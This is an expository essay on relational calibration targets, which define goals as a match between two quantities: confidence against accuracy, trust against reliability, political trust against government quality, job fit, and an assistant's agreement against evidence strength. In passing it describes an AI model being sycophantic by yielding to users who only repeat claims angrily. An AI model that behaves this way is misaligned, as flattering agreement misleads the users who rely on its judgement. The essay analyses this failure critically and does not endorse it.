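# Relational Calibration Targets: Defining a Goal as a Match Between Two Quantities

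## Goals where more is not always better

An AI assistant that always agrees with users is useless as an adviser, and so is one that never agrees. Either way, the answer is the same whether the user is right or wrong, so the user learns nothing from it. Users need an assistant that agrees when the case for a claim is good and disagrees when it is bad. No overall rate of agreement guarantees this, because an assistant that agrees with 60% of claims could be agreeing with the wrong ones.

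When more of a quality is not always better, a relational calibration target defines the goal as a match between that quality and a second quantity, rather than as a fixed level. For example, agreement should match the strength of the evidence, confidence should match accuracy, and reliance on a system should match its reliability.

Agreeableness, confidence and trust are constructs, which are qualities that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from indicators. Two indicators of an assistant's agreeableness are the share of users' claims it endorses and how often it drops a correct answer when a user objects. Many constructs, such as skill at arithmetic, are monotone, meaning that more is never worse. A construct is non-monotone if more of it is better up to some point and worse beyond it, so there can be too little or too much.

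*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an often-cited review, opens with examples of both errors, too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The first error is usually called misuse and the second disuse. A campaign for more trust in machines might have helped the paper mills but would have done harm on the bridge of the Royal Majesty.

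A rise in a non-monotone construct therefore cannot be judged good or bad without further information. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) applied this rule in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers on adjusting people's trust. They excluded studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation of the system, because nobody can judge whether extra trust is deserved without knowing about the system's ability.

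### The target in symbols

Call the construct C, and call the quantity it should match the referent, R. A relational target is then the goal

C = m(R),

where m is a stated mapping, a rule that gives the right value of C for each value of R. The error is C − m(R). A positive error means too much of the construct and a negative one too little, so the two failures keep their separate signs. A fixed band, by contrast, is a numeric range for C that stays the same whatever the circumstances, and R appears nowhere in it. On the Royal Majesty the crew's trust may have been perfectly sensible until the navigation system failed. R then fell, and C stayed where it was.

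If C and R share a scale, m can be "equals". Otherwise, somebody has to choose m, and the choice is substantive. For example, if a questionnaire measures trust from one to seven and the system is right in 83% of cases, it is not obvious whether the matching trust score is five or six.

Three cases run through the whole subject.

**Confidence and accuracy.** When a person or a language model assigns a probability to a claim, the construct is that stated confidence, and the referent is the share of claims given the same probability that turn out to be true. This is the simplest case because both quantities run from 0 to 1, so m is "equals".

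**Reliance and reliability.** Reliance means acting on a system's advice, and it can be observed only when the advice differs from the person's own judgement. The referent is the system's reliability, meaning how often it is right on a stated class of cases. Setting the rate of reliance equal to reliability would be a poor mapping. If a person is right 60% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the cases, the person should follow the system in every disagreement, not just 80% of them.

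**Agreement and evidence strength.** The construct is how far an assistant moves towards a user's claim. The referent is how far the user's information should move a belief in that claim. Where possible, this is expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the information is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a user only repeats the claim more angrily, the ratio is close to 1, and an assistant that gives way is being sycophantic.

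### Belief in proportion to evidence

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume stated the idea in *Of Miracles*: "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." His standard is whether the belief fits the evidence, not whether it turns out to be true. Hume says that someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons justly, but may still turn out to be wrong.

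Hume even supplied a mapping, in which one counts the past instances on each side and subtracts the smaller number from the larger to get the force of the evidence. He sensibly concludes that a hundred instances against fifty leave a doubtful expectation and a hundred against one leave a strong one. But taken literally, subtraction gives 1,050 instances against 1,000 the same force as 100 against 50, although the first ratio is nearly even and the second is two to one. The mapping m can therefore be wrong even when the construct and the referent are right.

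Weather forecasters made the advice checkable. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every forecast carry a number for the weight the forecaster gave it, and he reported the outcomes of 1,951 of his own forecasts. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that 98.5% of the forecasts Cooke had marked "almost certain" came true, as did 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. His weights separated better forecasts from worse ones, but we can't tell whether they were too high or too low, because "doubtful" is not a number we can compare with 78.7%.

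### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated and actual levels. Lichtenstein and colleagues define an assessor as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true statements among all those given a certain probability equals that probability. An assessor is overconfident if only 70% of the statements given a probability of 80% turn out true, and underconfident if 95% do. Because the definition applies to collections of statements, a single dry day does not refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain.

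Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart. In rain forecasting, this means giving higher probabilities to days when it will rain than to dry days. In an invented example, three forecasters predict rain for a town where it falls on 60 days out of 200.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Outcome | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% on all 200 days | Rain on 60 of 200 | Perfect | None |
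| Ben | 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 days | Rain on 45 of the 50 and 15 of the 150 | Perfect | Good |
| Cleo | 60% on Ben's 50 days, 40% on his other 150 | The same as for Ben | Poor | As good as Ben's |

Ada has learned only the town's average. Her numbers are correct, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Cleo knows as much about the weather as Ben does but reports it badly.

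The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that one score combines both abilities. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, so lower is better. It equals the uncertainty in the weather, plus the calibration error, minus the discrimination term. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three forecasters. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often rain followed it. The discrimination term is the average squared gap between how often rain followed each forecast and the town's overall rate of rain. Ada scores 0.21 + 0 − 0 = 0.21, Ben 0.21 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.09, and Cleo 0.21 + 0.09 − 0.12 = 0.18.

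Cleo beats Ada even though Cleo is badly calibrated and Ada is perfectly calibrated. Cleo's fault is also easier to repair, because anyone with her record can read her "60%" as 90% and her "40%" as 10%. Relabelling Ada's forecasts would not make them more informative. A calibration target therefore doesn't measure whether a forecaster knows anything, and someone who cares about that has to ask for discrimination as well.

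The terms used in the sources are easy to confuse. Murphy called the calibration term "reliability", which in work on automation means how often a system is right, and he called the other term "resolution". DTC's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a guide to judging weather forecasts, lists resolution and discrimination separately, though both concern whether the forecaster can tell a wet day from a dry one. Resolution is how much the outcomes differ when the forecast changes, and discrimination is how much the forecasts differ when the outcome changes.

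### How well people do it

Weather forecasters match their stated probabilities to observed frequencies well, at least with practice. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce United States Weather Bureau data on rain forecasts from 1967 and 1968, with more than 16,800 forecasts behind each curve. For the period immediately after the forecast, stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 0.03 on average. An earlier group of eight forecasters in Salt Lake City had set their rain probabilities too high over most of the range. The reviewers suggest this was because people more readily forgive a forecast that made them carry an umbrella for nothing than one that left them in the rain without one. If so, the forecasters were matching their numbers to the public's complaints rather than to how often it rained.

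Most other people do worse. When experimenters asked people for ranges that should contain an unknown quantity 98% of the time, 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside them.

In a 1962 study covered by the review, Oskamp gave judges 200 personality-test profiles of men in a veterans' hospital and asked them whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient, and how sure they were. The undergraduate judges were overconfident overall, with 70% accuracy and 78% average confidence. But on the easy profiles, all the groups, including experienced clinicians, were underconfident, with 87% accuracy and 83% confidence. The undergraduates' overall average therefore hid their underconfidence on the easy profiles.

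Oskamp then taught half of the undergraduates rules for reading the profiles. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their confidence stayed at 78%. The other half got feedback on their calibration. Their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Both halves narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, the first by becoming more accurate and the second by becoming less confident. The target C = m(R) doesn't distinguish between these two changes, though the person who sets it usually prefers one of them.

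### Trust in automation

The same idea entered engineering in the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces it from Muir's 1987 model for calibrating a user's trust in decision aids, through Lee and Moray's 1994 work, to Lee and See's 2004 review.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their best-known diagram plots a person's trust against the automation's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. In the notation C = m(R), trust is C, capability is R and the diagonal is m. Like Murphy, they use the term resolution for their counterpart to discrimination. Resolution is poor when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. They also describe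 specificity, which is the degree to which trust follows the separate functions and modes of a system rather than the system as a whole, and follows capability from moment to moment rather than only over the long run. An autopilot that is excellent in one mode and poor in another has no single R, so an operator with a single level of trust in it will be wrong about at least one of the modes.

A high general level of trust is evidently not the same as overtrust. In a 1993 experiment cited in the review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do, though the result comes from only one condition of one experiment.

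Trust also differs from reliance, so calibrating one may not calibrate the other. In Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

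Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and 2022 and found no settled definition of the goal, despite nearly four decades of this work. The papers use the terms calibrated trust, appropriate reliance, warranted trust and justified trust, often interchangeably, and several have more than one definition.

The same user can meet one definition of appropriate trust and fall short of another. Suppose a system is right on 80% of a set of tasks, and a user believes exactly that and follows it every time. By Mehrotra and colleagues' own definition, her trust is appropriate because her belief about the system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. Another definition in their collection measures the fraction of tasks on which a person uses a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. She scores 80%, and every remaining task is a case of overtrust. A definition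 of justified trust requires that she can predict the system's answers, which she may not be able to do.

"Her trust should be appropriate" therefore becomes a target only once someone defines C and how to observe it, R and the class of cases it covers, and m. For this user, C might be how often she follows the system when it contradicts her, R might be the system's accuracy on those same tasks, and m might be the rule that she should follow it whenever R is higher than her own accuracy on them.

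## Deciding whether a construct has something to match

An assistant can joke too much or too little, so humour is non-monotone. But it is hard to name a second quantity that the amount of joking ought to equal. Anyone can write C = m(R) for any two quantities, so whoever sets a relational target first has to check that the proposed referent is suitable. Five tests cover the main ways a referent can fail.

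1. **Independence.** The referent exists independently of the construct.
2. **Reason.** There is a reason why the construct ought to follow the referent.
3. **Estimation.** Somebody can estimate the referent.
4. **Comparison.** Somebody can compare the referent with the construct.
5. **Alteration.** Whoever is under judgement cannot cheaply alter the referent.

Without independence, the two quantities match automatically. If a company defines its chatbot's trustworthiness as the average trust rating that users give it, trust matches trustworthiness however bad the chatbot is. The dependence can also be causal. A sound bank can fail because depositors stop trusting it and withdraw their money. Their distrust then matches the bank's condition, but only because their withdrawals caused it.

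A match needs a reason. A tutor's friendliness could be matched to the outdoor temperature, which exists independently, is easy to measure and is beyond the tutor's control, but nobody would benefit. Giving a reason means explaining what goes wrong when the construct is above the referent and when it is below. If only one direction does harm, the goal should be a minimum or a maximum. Caplan (1987), in *Person-Environment Fit Theory and Organizations*, describes employees who can choose when to take part in decisions. More opportunity to participate reduces their strain until it meets their need. Opportunity beyond that may make little difference, because they can decline.

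A referent can exist and matter but still be impossible to estimate. A historian's claims about the contents of a lost manuscript are true or false, but if no copy survives, nobody can check whether her confidence matches her accuracy. An estimate of the referent does not have to be exact, but its error has to be smaller than the mismatch one hopes to detect.

Comparing two quantities requires a shared scale or a defensible mapping between their scales. In Caplan's example, a researcher can ask a car mechanic how many hours of technical updates his job requires him to read each week and how many hours he can read. Subtracting one answer from the other makes sense. Subtracting a dominance score on a personality test from a description of the firm's participation policy would make no sense, although both concern control at work. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) makes the same requirement of research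 on jobs, because otherwise nobody can tell whether one quantity equals, exceeds or falls short of the other.

The alteration test guards against people creating a match by changing the referent instead of the construct. A school might judge teachers by whether their help matches their pupils' needs, but let the teachers report those needs. A teacher who gives little help could then report that the pupils need little. Changing the referent can also be legitimate. Engineers might improve a system until its reliability matches people's reliance on it, which is difficult and useful. The test rules out a referent only if it is easier to change than the construct is to correct.

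### Political trust

Stoker, Jennings and Norris argue in *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?* that whether falling trust in government is bad depends on whether the government deserves to be trusted, although people often talk about the fall as bad in itself. Pippa Norris developed the idea into a book, *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), where she describes trustworthiness as an informal contract. Citizens authorise officials to act for them and expect competency, integrity and impartiality, but cannot be sure that the officials will meet those expectations.

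People either trust or mistrust a government, and the government either deserves trust or does not, which gives four cells. In two of them the judgement is warranted, and Norris calls both "skeptical". The two errors are credulous trust, which overestimates the government, and cynical mistrust, which underestimates it. Stoker and colleagues, who call credulous trust "compliant trust", placed 58 societies in these cells by comparing public confidence in national political institutions with World Bank estimates of how well each country is governed.

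| | The government is trustworthy | The government is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Warranted trust: Norway, Sweden | Credulous trust: China, Russia, Belarus, Bangladesh, Pakistan |
| **People mistrust it** | Cynical mistrust: the United States, Australia and France lie on the border between this cell and warranted trust | Warranted mistrust: Iraq, Mexico, Peru |

Both measures are continuous, so a country near a border can change cells if someone draws the line elsewhere.

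Norris (2022), in *Trust in Government Redux*, tests the idea on about 80 societies. Her measure of trust is a 100-point index built from survey questions about the government, parliament, political parties and the civil service, asked between 2017 and 2021. She first compared trust with what the same people thought of their government. Those who saw less corruption and were happier with the political system trusted more, whether or not their country had free media. She does not take this as proof that their trust was accurate, because people who trust a government out of party loyalty may also rate it as more honest for that reason, which means perceived quality is not very independent of trust.

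For a referent that does better, Norris turned to outside assessments. She used the World Bank's six Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover matters such as the rule of law and the control of corruption, and an index of liberal democracy from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts score countries. She also used V-Dem data on freedom of expression to divide the countries into open and closed societies. In the 43 open societies, trust rose with every one of these measures. In the 35 closed societies she found no significant relation between trust and most of the World Bank's indicators, and trust was higher where the regime was more autocratic. (Her text is inconsistent about one of the six, voice and accountability, which she reports both as unrelated to trust and as negatively related to it.)

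Openness alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Norris split the open societies by level of education, the positive relation held in the more educated ones, but in the less educated ones the only significant correlations were negative.

Norris considers three explanations for the high trust in some closed societies, and each implies a different problem with C = m(R). If people hide their mistrust because they fear punishment, the survey has measured C wrongly. She cites experiments with indirect questions suggesting that direct questions inflate reported support for leaders in repressive states. If people believe propaganda, C itself is too high. If they want security and growth from a government more than democracy, their trust may follow an R that she did not measure. Stoker and colleagues expect that many countries would change cells if the referent were policy performance, such as economic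 growth.

A review of *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023) objects to the word "credulous", since people whose only news comes from the state are hardly gullible for accepting it. The reviewer also complains that dividing countries into just open and closed puts Croatia with China, and doubts that partisans in polarised countries will ever agree on how competent a leader is.

Other critics question the indicators themselves. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's account of its revised method, defines all six indicators as perceptions. The Bank combines 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and assessments by experts. Its team concedes that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions, but defends their use because corruption often leaves no paper trail and because a government can game outsiders' judgements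 less easily than an indicator that tracks particular policies. The indicators therefore do fairly well on the alteration test. Their independence is less secure, because a good public mood could raise both the trust index and the scores in the household surveys. Jiang and colleagues also decline to merge the six indicators into one score, which they say would be too broad to interpret, whereas Norris's analysis includes a summary index that does merge them.

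Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, asks whether the indicators measure governance at all. This doubt is more basic than earlier critics' complaints of bias and lack of comparability, because if the indicators don't measure governance, researchers are using the wrong data and not merely poor data.

V-Dem's expert scores have faced a similar challenge. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at more objective signs of democracy, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of the worldwide decline over the last decade that expert scores suggest. The experts may be biased, or leaders may be undermining democracy in subtler ways that election results don't reveal, a possibility Little and Meng accept they cannot rule out. Researchers have since looked for undue pessimism among expert coders and report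 no evidence of it. They also point out that apparently objective indicators involve judgement too, for example about what counts as an election.

Trustworthiness is therefore a reasonable referent for political trust, but it is hard to estimate and hard to compare with trust. We have no way to map a given standard of government to the score it deserves on a 100-point trust index, which is why Norris relies on correlations across countries. Those correlations would stay the same if everyone in every country trusted their government 20 points more. In the terms used for weather forecasts, they measure discrimination, but a target also requires calibration. So the evidence can support the claim that Norwegians have better grounds for trust than Iraqis do, but not the claim that Norwegians trust their government by the right amount.

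### The fit between a person and a job

Work psychologists have long compared pairs of quantities. *Person-Environment Fit in Organizations* (Edwards, 2008) traces modern research on how well people match their surroundings to Frank Parsons, who in 1909 advised people to choose an occupation by comparing themselves with what different jobs require and offer. Two versions of this match grew out of the idea. Demands–abilities fit is how well a person's abilities meet the demands of the job, and needs–supplies fit is how well the job supplies what the person needs or values.

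These versions can give one construct two referents. In an invented example, an engineer can handle work of complexity 8 on a ten-point scale, but she is caring for a sick parent and wants work of complexity 4. Her job's complexity should be 8 if it should match her ability and 4 if it should match what she wants, and measurement can't settle which it should match. She and her employer may prefer different answers. Sometimes the two versions agree. As the ILO Encyclopaedia notes, an overloaded employee may both fail to meet the employer's demands and lose something he needs himself.

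Edwards therefore asks that any theory of fit specify at least which version it means, and whether it concerns the actual person and job or the employee's perception of them. (He adds another version, supplementary fit, which is similarity to the other people in the workplace.) The theory should also explain why fit has its supposed effects, and whether exceeding the match is as bad as falling short. After reviewing nearly a century of work, he concludes that most theories are far from meeting these standards and that recent ones are no stronger than those from decades earlier.

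Nonetheless, some evidence suggests that a match can matter even when neither quantity does by itself. Caplan reports a study of 318 men in 23 occupations, who described how complex their jobs were and how complex they wanted them to be. Depression was lowest among men whose jobs were about as complex as they wished, and higher among those whose jobs were too complex or too simple for them. Neither actual nor desired complexity was significantly related to depression by itself. The effect was small, with fit accounting for about 7% of the variation in depression. The men also supplied all the data themselves, so some may have called their jobs unsuitable because they were depressed.

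The same research shows why a level alone can mislead. Family physicians and assembly-line workers both reported very heavy workloads, but only the physicians had about as much work as they wanted. Measuring only workload would have missed this difference.

*Person-environment fit* (2018), a review of the field, describes a basic principle of the theory: outcomes are best when the two sides are compatible, whether both are low, medium or high. The equation C = m(R) implies the same, because the error is zero when someone who wants a dull job has one and when someone who wants a hard job has one. But these two cases may not be equally good, and Edwards considers a theory stronger if it specifies whether the absolute levels also matter.

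The two referents also differ in how easily someone can alter them. Raising an employee's ability requires training, which takes time and is useful, whereas what employees want can simply fall. Caplan warns that higher employee satisfaction is not enough to show that a programme to make work more challenging has succeeded, since employees may have lowered their aspirations. An employer held accountable for needs–supplies fit could achieve it by persuading people to expect less.

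### Risk, help, praise and reward

**Perceived risk and actual risk.** When people estimate how likely an accident is, their answer is on the same scale as the true frequency. People who underestimate a risk take too few precautions, and people who overestimate it waste effort or avoid things they would enjoy. The true frequency is easy to estimate for car crashes, which are common, and hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened. Fear is a worse construct here than perceived probability, because people may reasonably fear a slow death more than an equally likely quick one.

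**A tutor's help and the learner's need.** A learner with too little help gets stuck, and one with too much never practises the difficult step. The tutor can estimate need by letting the learner attempt a problem alone, but each hint makes it harder to tell how the learner would have done without it. Need also depends partly on help, because a learner who always receives the answer may come to need it.

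**Praise and the quality of the work.** When praise follows quality, people can learn from it which of their efforts succeeded. But praise is hard to compare between people, because "good" from a severe editor may mean more than "brilliant" from a generous one, and only readers who know the editor can work out how much quality each word indicates. Praise could also be matched to something other than quality. A teacher, for example, may want it to follow a pupil's improvement instead.

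**Reward and contribution.** Many people think it fair that those who contribute more should receive more. But contributions to joint work may have no separate sizes. If two people carry a piano upstairs and neither could have moved it alone, the whole result depends on each of them, so adding up their contributions counts it twice. Contribution can also fail the alteration test when employees describe their own part in a project, since claiming credit is easier than doing more work.

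### Humour, warmth and taste

Humour has a right amount in many situations. A joke can ruin a condolence letter but improve a dull speech. The right amount is the one that has the best effects or that people like best, and one finds it by varying the humour and looking at the results. This "best level of humour" fails the independence test because it is a value of the construct itself, not a second quantity that the construct could match.

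Warmth looks more promising, because one can ask users how much of it they want and compare the answer with how much they get. Needs–supplies fit makes the same comparison for jobs. The result is a coherent target for satisfying users, and it may be a good one. It differs from a target for trust, though, because a system's error rate can show that a user trusts it too much, whereas no fact about warmth makes a wish for a very warm assistant mistaken. The objection that so much warmth will make the user lonely or dependent is about consequences. A preference can also be easy to change, since an assistant that is warm every day may lead its users to expect warmth.

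A reply's formality has an obvious quantity to match, the formality of the other person's message, but there is no general reason to match it. The message's formality exists before the reply, and anyone can estimate the two and compare them. Replying casually to a casual greeting is good manners, but someone who asks in slang what to do about an overdose needs clear instructions, and it hardly matters whether they are in slang.

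Agreement on matters of taste fails the reason test too. A user's statement that coriander is delicious is strong evidence that the user likes coriander and no evidence that anyone else should. Using the verdict of critics as the referent for agreement about novels or films also fails the test, even though that verdict exists independently of the assistant and a survey can measure it. A reader who was bored by an admired novel has made no error that agreeing with the critics would correct. Agreement about what the critics thought does have a referent, because that is a question of fact. So does agreement about factual claims inside a judgement of taste, such as whether a wine has gone off or a poem keeps its metre.

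### Moral and political questions

Many moral and political disagreements also contain a factual part. For example, how far an assistant agrees that a higher minimum wage reduces employment should depend on the evidence. People can still dispute the rest, such as whether the higher wage is fair, once they know its effects. The two parts can be hard to separate. "Is democracy in decline?" sounds like a factual question, but the answer depends partly on what counts as democracy.

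Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. They point out that "slavery is wrong" is at least as secure as most factual claims, and that an assistant that agreed just as readily with its denial would be making a mistake. People also argue about morality as if there were something to get right. They offer reasons, look for counterexamples, and sometimes change their minds when someone exposes an inconsistency. Disagreement does not prove that there is no answer, since people also disagree about whether vaccines are safe.

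Opponents reply that disagreement about vaccines tends to shrink among people who know the evidence, but two people can accept all the same facts about abortion and still disagree about whether it is wrong. On some anti-realist views, a moral claim expresses an attitude, so there is no moral truth for agreement to reflect. "Slavery is wrong" is then secure because many people firmly share that attitude. Moral argument still makes sense, because people want their attitudes to be consistent and can discover that they are not. The realist can answer that someone could defend slavery with perfect consistency and still be wrong.

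Moral truth is a difficult calibration target whether realists or anti-realists are right. Forecasters who say "70%" on many days find out how often it rained, but nobody finds out what share of the moral claims held with 70% confidence were true. Anyone estimating the moral truth has to use their own moral judgement, so a score for matching it would largely measure agreement with the estimator. A realist can say that the referent passes the independence test but is hard to estimate, while an anti-realist says that it fails the independence test. Replacing moral truth with majority opinion makes estimation easy but removes the reason to aim for a match, since majorities have supported terrible things.

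This doesn't make every moral target impossible. Where almost all moral outlooks agree, as they do on torturing people for fun, both sides can accept the same answer while disagreeing about what makes it correct. On contested questions, developers can require an assistant to get the factual premises right and not to change its verdict to please the user. They can check the second requirement by asking as users with opposing views, without deciding which view is right. But a single number for how far an assistant ought to agree that abortion is wrong would wrongly suggest that something had been measured.

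The table lists the weakest test for each pair of construct and referent.

| Construct | Candidate referent | Weakest test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Accuracy | Estimation: it takes many claims to measure accuracy |
| Reliance on a system | The system's reliability | Comparison: the right rate of reliance also depends on the person's own accuracy |
| Agreement on factual claims | Evidence strength | Estimation: likelihood ratios are seldom known |
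| Political trust | The government's trustworthiness | Estimation: the main indicators rely on perceptions and expert judgement |
| Complexity of a job | The employee's ability | Reason: the employee may not want all the complexity she can handle |
| Complexity of a job | The complexity the employee wants | Alteration: aspirations can fall |
| Perceived risk | Actual risk | Estimation: rare disasters leave few data |
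| A tutor's help | The learner's need | Estimation: help obscures what the learner could do alone |
| Praise | Quality of the work | Comparison: people use words of praise differently |
| Reward | Contribution | Estimation: joint work may have no separable parts |
| Humour | The level with the best effects | Independence: this is a level of humour, not a second quantity |
| Warmth | The warmth the user wants | Reason: it justifies a target for satisfaction only |
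| Formality | The other person's formality | Reason: mirroring is often beside the point |
| Agreement on taste | The verdict of critics | Reason: someone who dissents has made no error |
| Agreement on moral and political values | Moral truth | Independence, according to anti-realists; estimation, according to many realists |

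## Choosing between a fixed range, a match and a decision rule

Even when a construct has a suitable referent, someone still has to choose the form of its target. A fixed range requires the construct to stay within the same limits everywhere, while a match requires it to change with the referent. For a choice such as whether to take a system's advice, the best target is usually a decision rule, under which a person does one thing when the referent is above a threshold and another when it is below.

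### Where bands come from

The case for a fixed range usually starts from an inverted U, a curve on which results improve as the construct rises, peak, and then get worse. If there is a peak, it seems natural to draw a range around it and ask people to stay inside. Grant and Schwartz (2011), in *Too Much Of A Good Thing*, trace evidence for such curves in psychology and argue that researchers have overlooked how common they are. They recommend Aristotle's idea of the mean as a guide to happiness and success.

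In *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management*, Pierce and Aguinis (2013) propose that everything in management that seems steadily beneficial reaches a point beyond which more of it is useless or harmful. One of their examples is assertiveness. Participants in one set of studies named both too much and too little of it as weaknesses of leaders.

This proposal covers two curves, one where results fall after a peak and one where they only level off. Pierce and Aguinis count levelling off as too much of a good thing because further effort is wasted. But if results only level off, an upper limit saves effort without preventing harm, so the construct isn't really non-monotone.

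The peak also differs between jobs. Pierce and Aguinis describe a study by Le and colleagues in which performance rose with conscientiousness up to a point and then fell, and this point was lower in simple jobs than in complex ones. An employer who applied the upper limit from simple jobs to complex jobs could turn away some of the best candidates. Pierce and Aguinis conclude that the turning point depends on the context, so their evidence supports a relational target better than a fixed band. In the notation C = m(R), C is conscientiousness, R is the complexity of the job, and m gives the best level of conscientiousness for each level of complexity.

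### Peaks that may not exist

Researchers usually test for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic equation, whose graph is a parabola, and checking whether the squared term is statistically significant. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) objects that this method finds peaks where there are none. For example, the curve y = log(x) rises steeply and then ever more slowly, but it never falls. A parabola cannot flatten out and stay flat, so one that fits both parts of the curve well may have to turn downwards at the far end. Simonsohn's published paper, *Two Lines* (2018), reports that in some scenarios the quadratic method wrongly finds a U shape 100% of the time.

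Simonsohn instead fits two straight lines, one to the low values of x and one to the high values. The result is evidence of an inverted U only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and both slopes are statistically significant. The hard part is deciding where to divide the data. He calls his procedure for this "Robin Hood" because it picks a dividing point that strengthens the weaker line and weakens the stronger one.

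A reader, Yair Heller, soon found that the test gave false positives about 20% of the time when the data were noisier in the flat part of the curve than in the rest. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that don't assume equal noise throughout.

A false peak could lead someone to set a fixed target range around it. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) re-examined a published study of 188 pairs of workers and supervisors. The workers rated how much they used AI on a seven-point scale, and the supervisors rated the workers' creativity. The study fitted a parabola and reported that creativity rose with AI use up to a maximum and should decline beyond it. The inverted U was far from significant on the two-lines test (p = .81).

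The downturn at high AI use came from the data on workers who hardly used AI. About 38% of the workers scored from 1 up to 2, where creativity rose steeply with AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers with scores below 2, the downturn disappeared, although all the heavy users were still in the data. A manager who had capped AI use at the supposed peak would have based the cap mainly on people who hardly used AI.

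Not everyone accepts Simonsohn's remedy. *With or Without U?* also calls the usual test flawed but derives a different replacement. Simonsohn replies that replacements of this type are valid only if the true relationship is quadratic, which researchers seldom have reason to assume. In *Post publication review succeeds two lines edition*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) says he doesn't really accept the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that Simonsohn and Heller share. Besides significance, someone setting a band needs to know where the peak is and how much harm people do by missing it. The Robin Hood dividing point does not locate the peak, because Simonsohn designed it to detect a change of direction.

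Questionnaires can also fail to show a peak that exists. In *The Too Little / Too Much Scale*, raters judged leaders' behaviour twice, first on an ordinary five-point scale and then on a scale from −4 (much too little) through 0 (the right amount) to +4 (much too much). The first set of ratings showed only straight-line relationships with performance, while the second showed inverted Us. A rater who answers "too much" has already compared the leader's behaviour with what the situation required. The second scale therefore measures C − m(R), with the rater supplying both R and m.

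### A band that rewards guessing

Even a genuine inverted U can lead to a bad band. Suppose an assistant answers questions on two groups of topics, and users make equally many claims about each. The best rate of agreement is 80% for one group and 20% for the other, because those are the shares of claims that are well supported. Suppose too that harm grows with the square of the distance from the best rate. If the assistant agrees with x% of claims on every topic, the average harm is

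½(x − 80)² + ½(x − 20)² = (x − 50)² + 900.

A researcher who pooled all the topics would find an inverted U, with users doing best when x is 50%. The two-lines test would correctly detect this pattern, but 50% is not the best rate for any topic.

The developer now adopts a band of 40 to 60% agreement and tests two models on 100 claims from each group. Set A has 80 well-supported claims, and set B has 20. The first model flips a coin for each claim. It agrees with about 50 claims in each set and passes on both, although about half of its verdicts are wrong. The second model agrees with exactly the well-supported claims, 80 in set A and 20 in set B, so it makes no mistakes but fails on both sets. To pass, it would have to reject 20 well-supported claims in set A and accept 20 badly supported ones in set B.

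Changing the limits would not solve the problem, because any range that includes both 20% and 80% also includes 50%. If the two sets were tested together, the perfect model would pass, since it agrees with 100 of the 200 claims, but so would a model that agreed with all 100 badly supported claims and no others.

### When a band is good enough

A fixed range is easier to check than a match. A developer can count agreements in a log without deciding which claims are well supported, and an outside auditor with the same log will get the same count. A fixed range also works for traits such as humour, which have no second quantity to match.

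A band is also right when the referent hardly varies. In the equation above, the harm that remains at the best fixed rate is 900, which is the variance of the topics' best rates, each 30 points from their average of 50. If the best rates were 48% and 52%, only 4 would remain, and estimating the referent for each topic would hardly be worth the trouble. For example, desk workers in ordinary clothes need much the same temperature every day, so the building manager can keep the heating within a range of a few degrees without asking them each morning.

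Following a bad estimate of the referent can be worse than ignoring the referent. If the developer's estimates of the best rate are typically off by more than 30 percentage points, an assistant that follows them will do more harm on average than one that agrees with a fixed 50% of claims.

A band can also serve as an alarm. If an assistant's agreement rate jumps from 55% to 85% in a week while users keep asking about the same things, something has changed, even if nobody knows what the rate should be. The developer should then find the cause instead of just forcing the rate back into the band.

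### A tolerance around the referent

The two kinds of target can be combined. A tolerance allows the construct to differ from its matching value by at most a stated amount t, so the target is

|C − m(R)| ≤ t.

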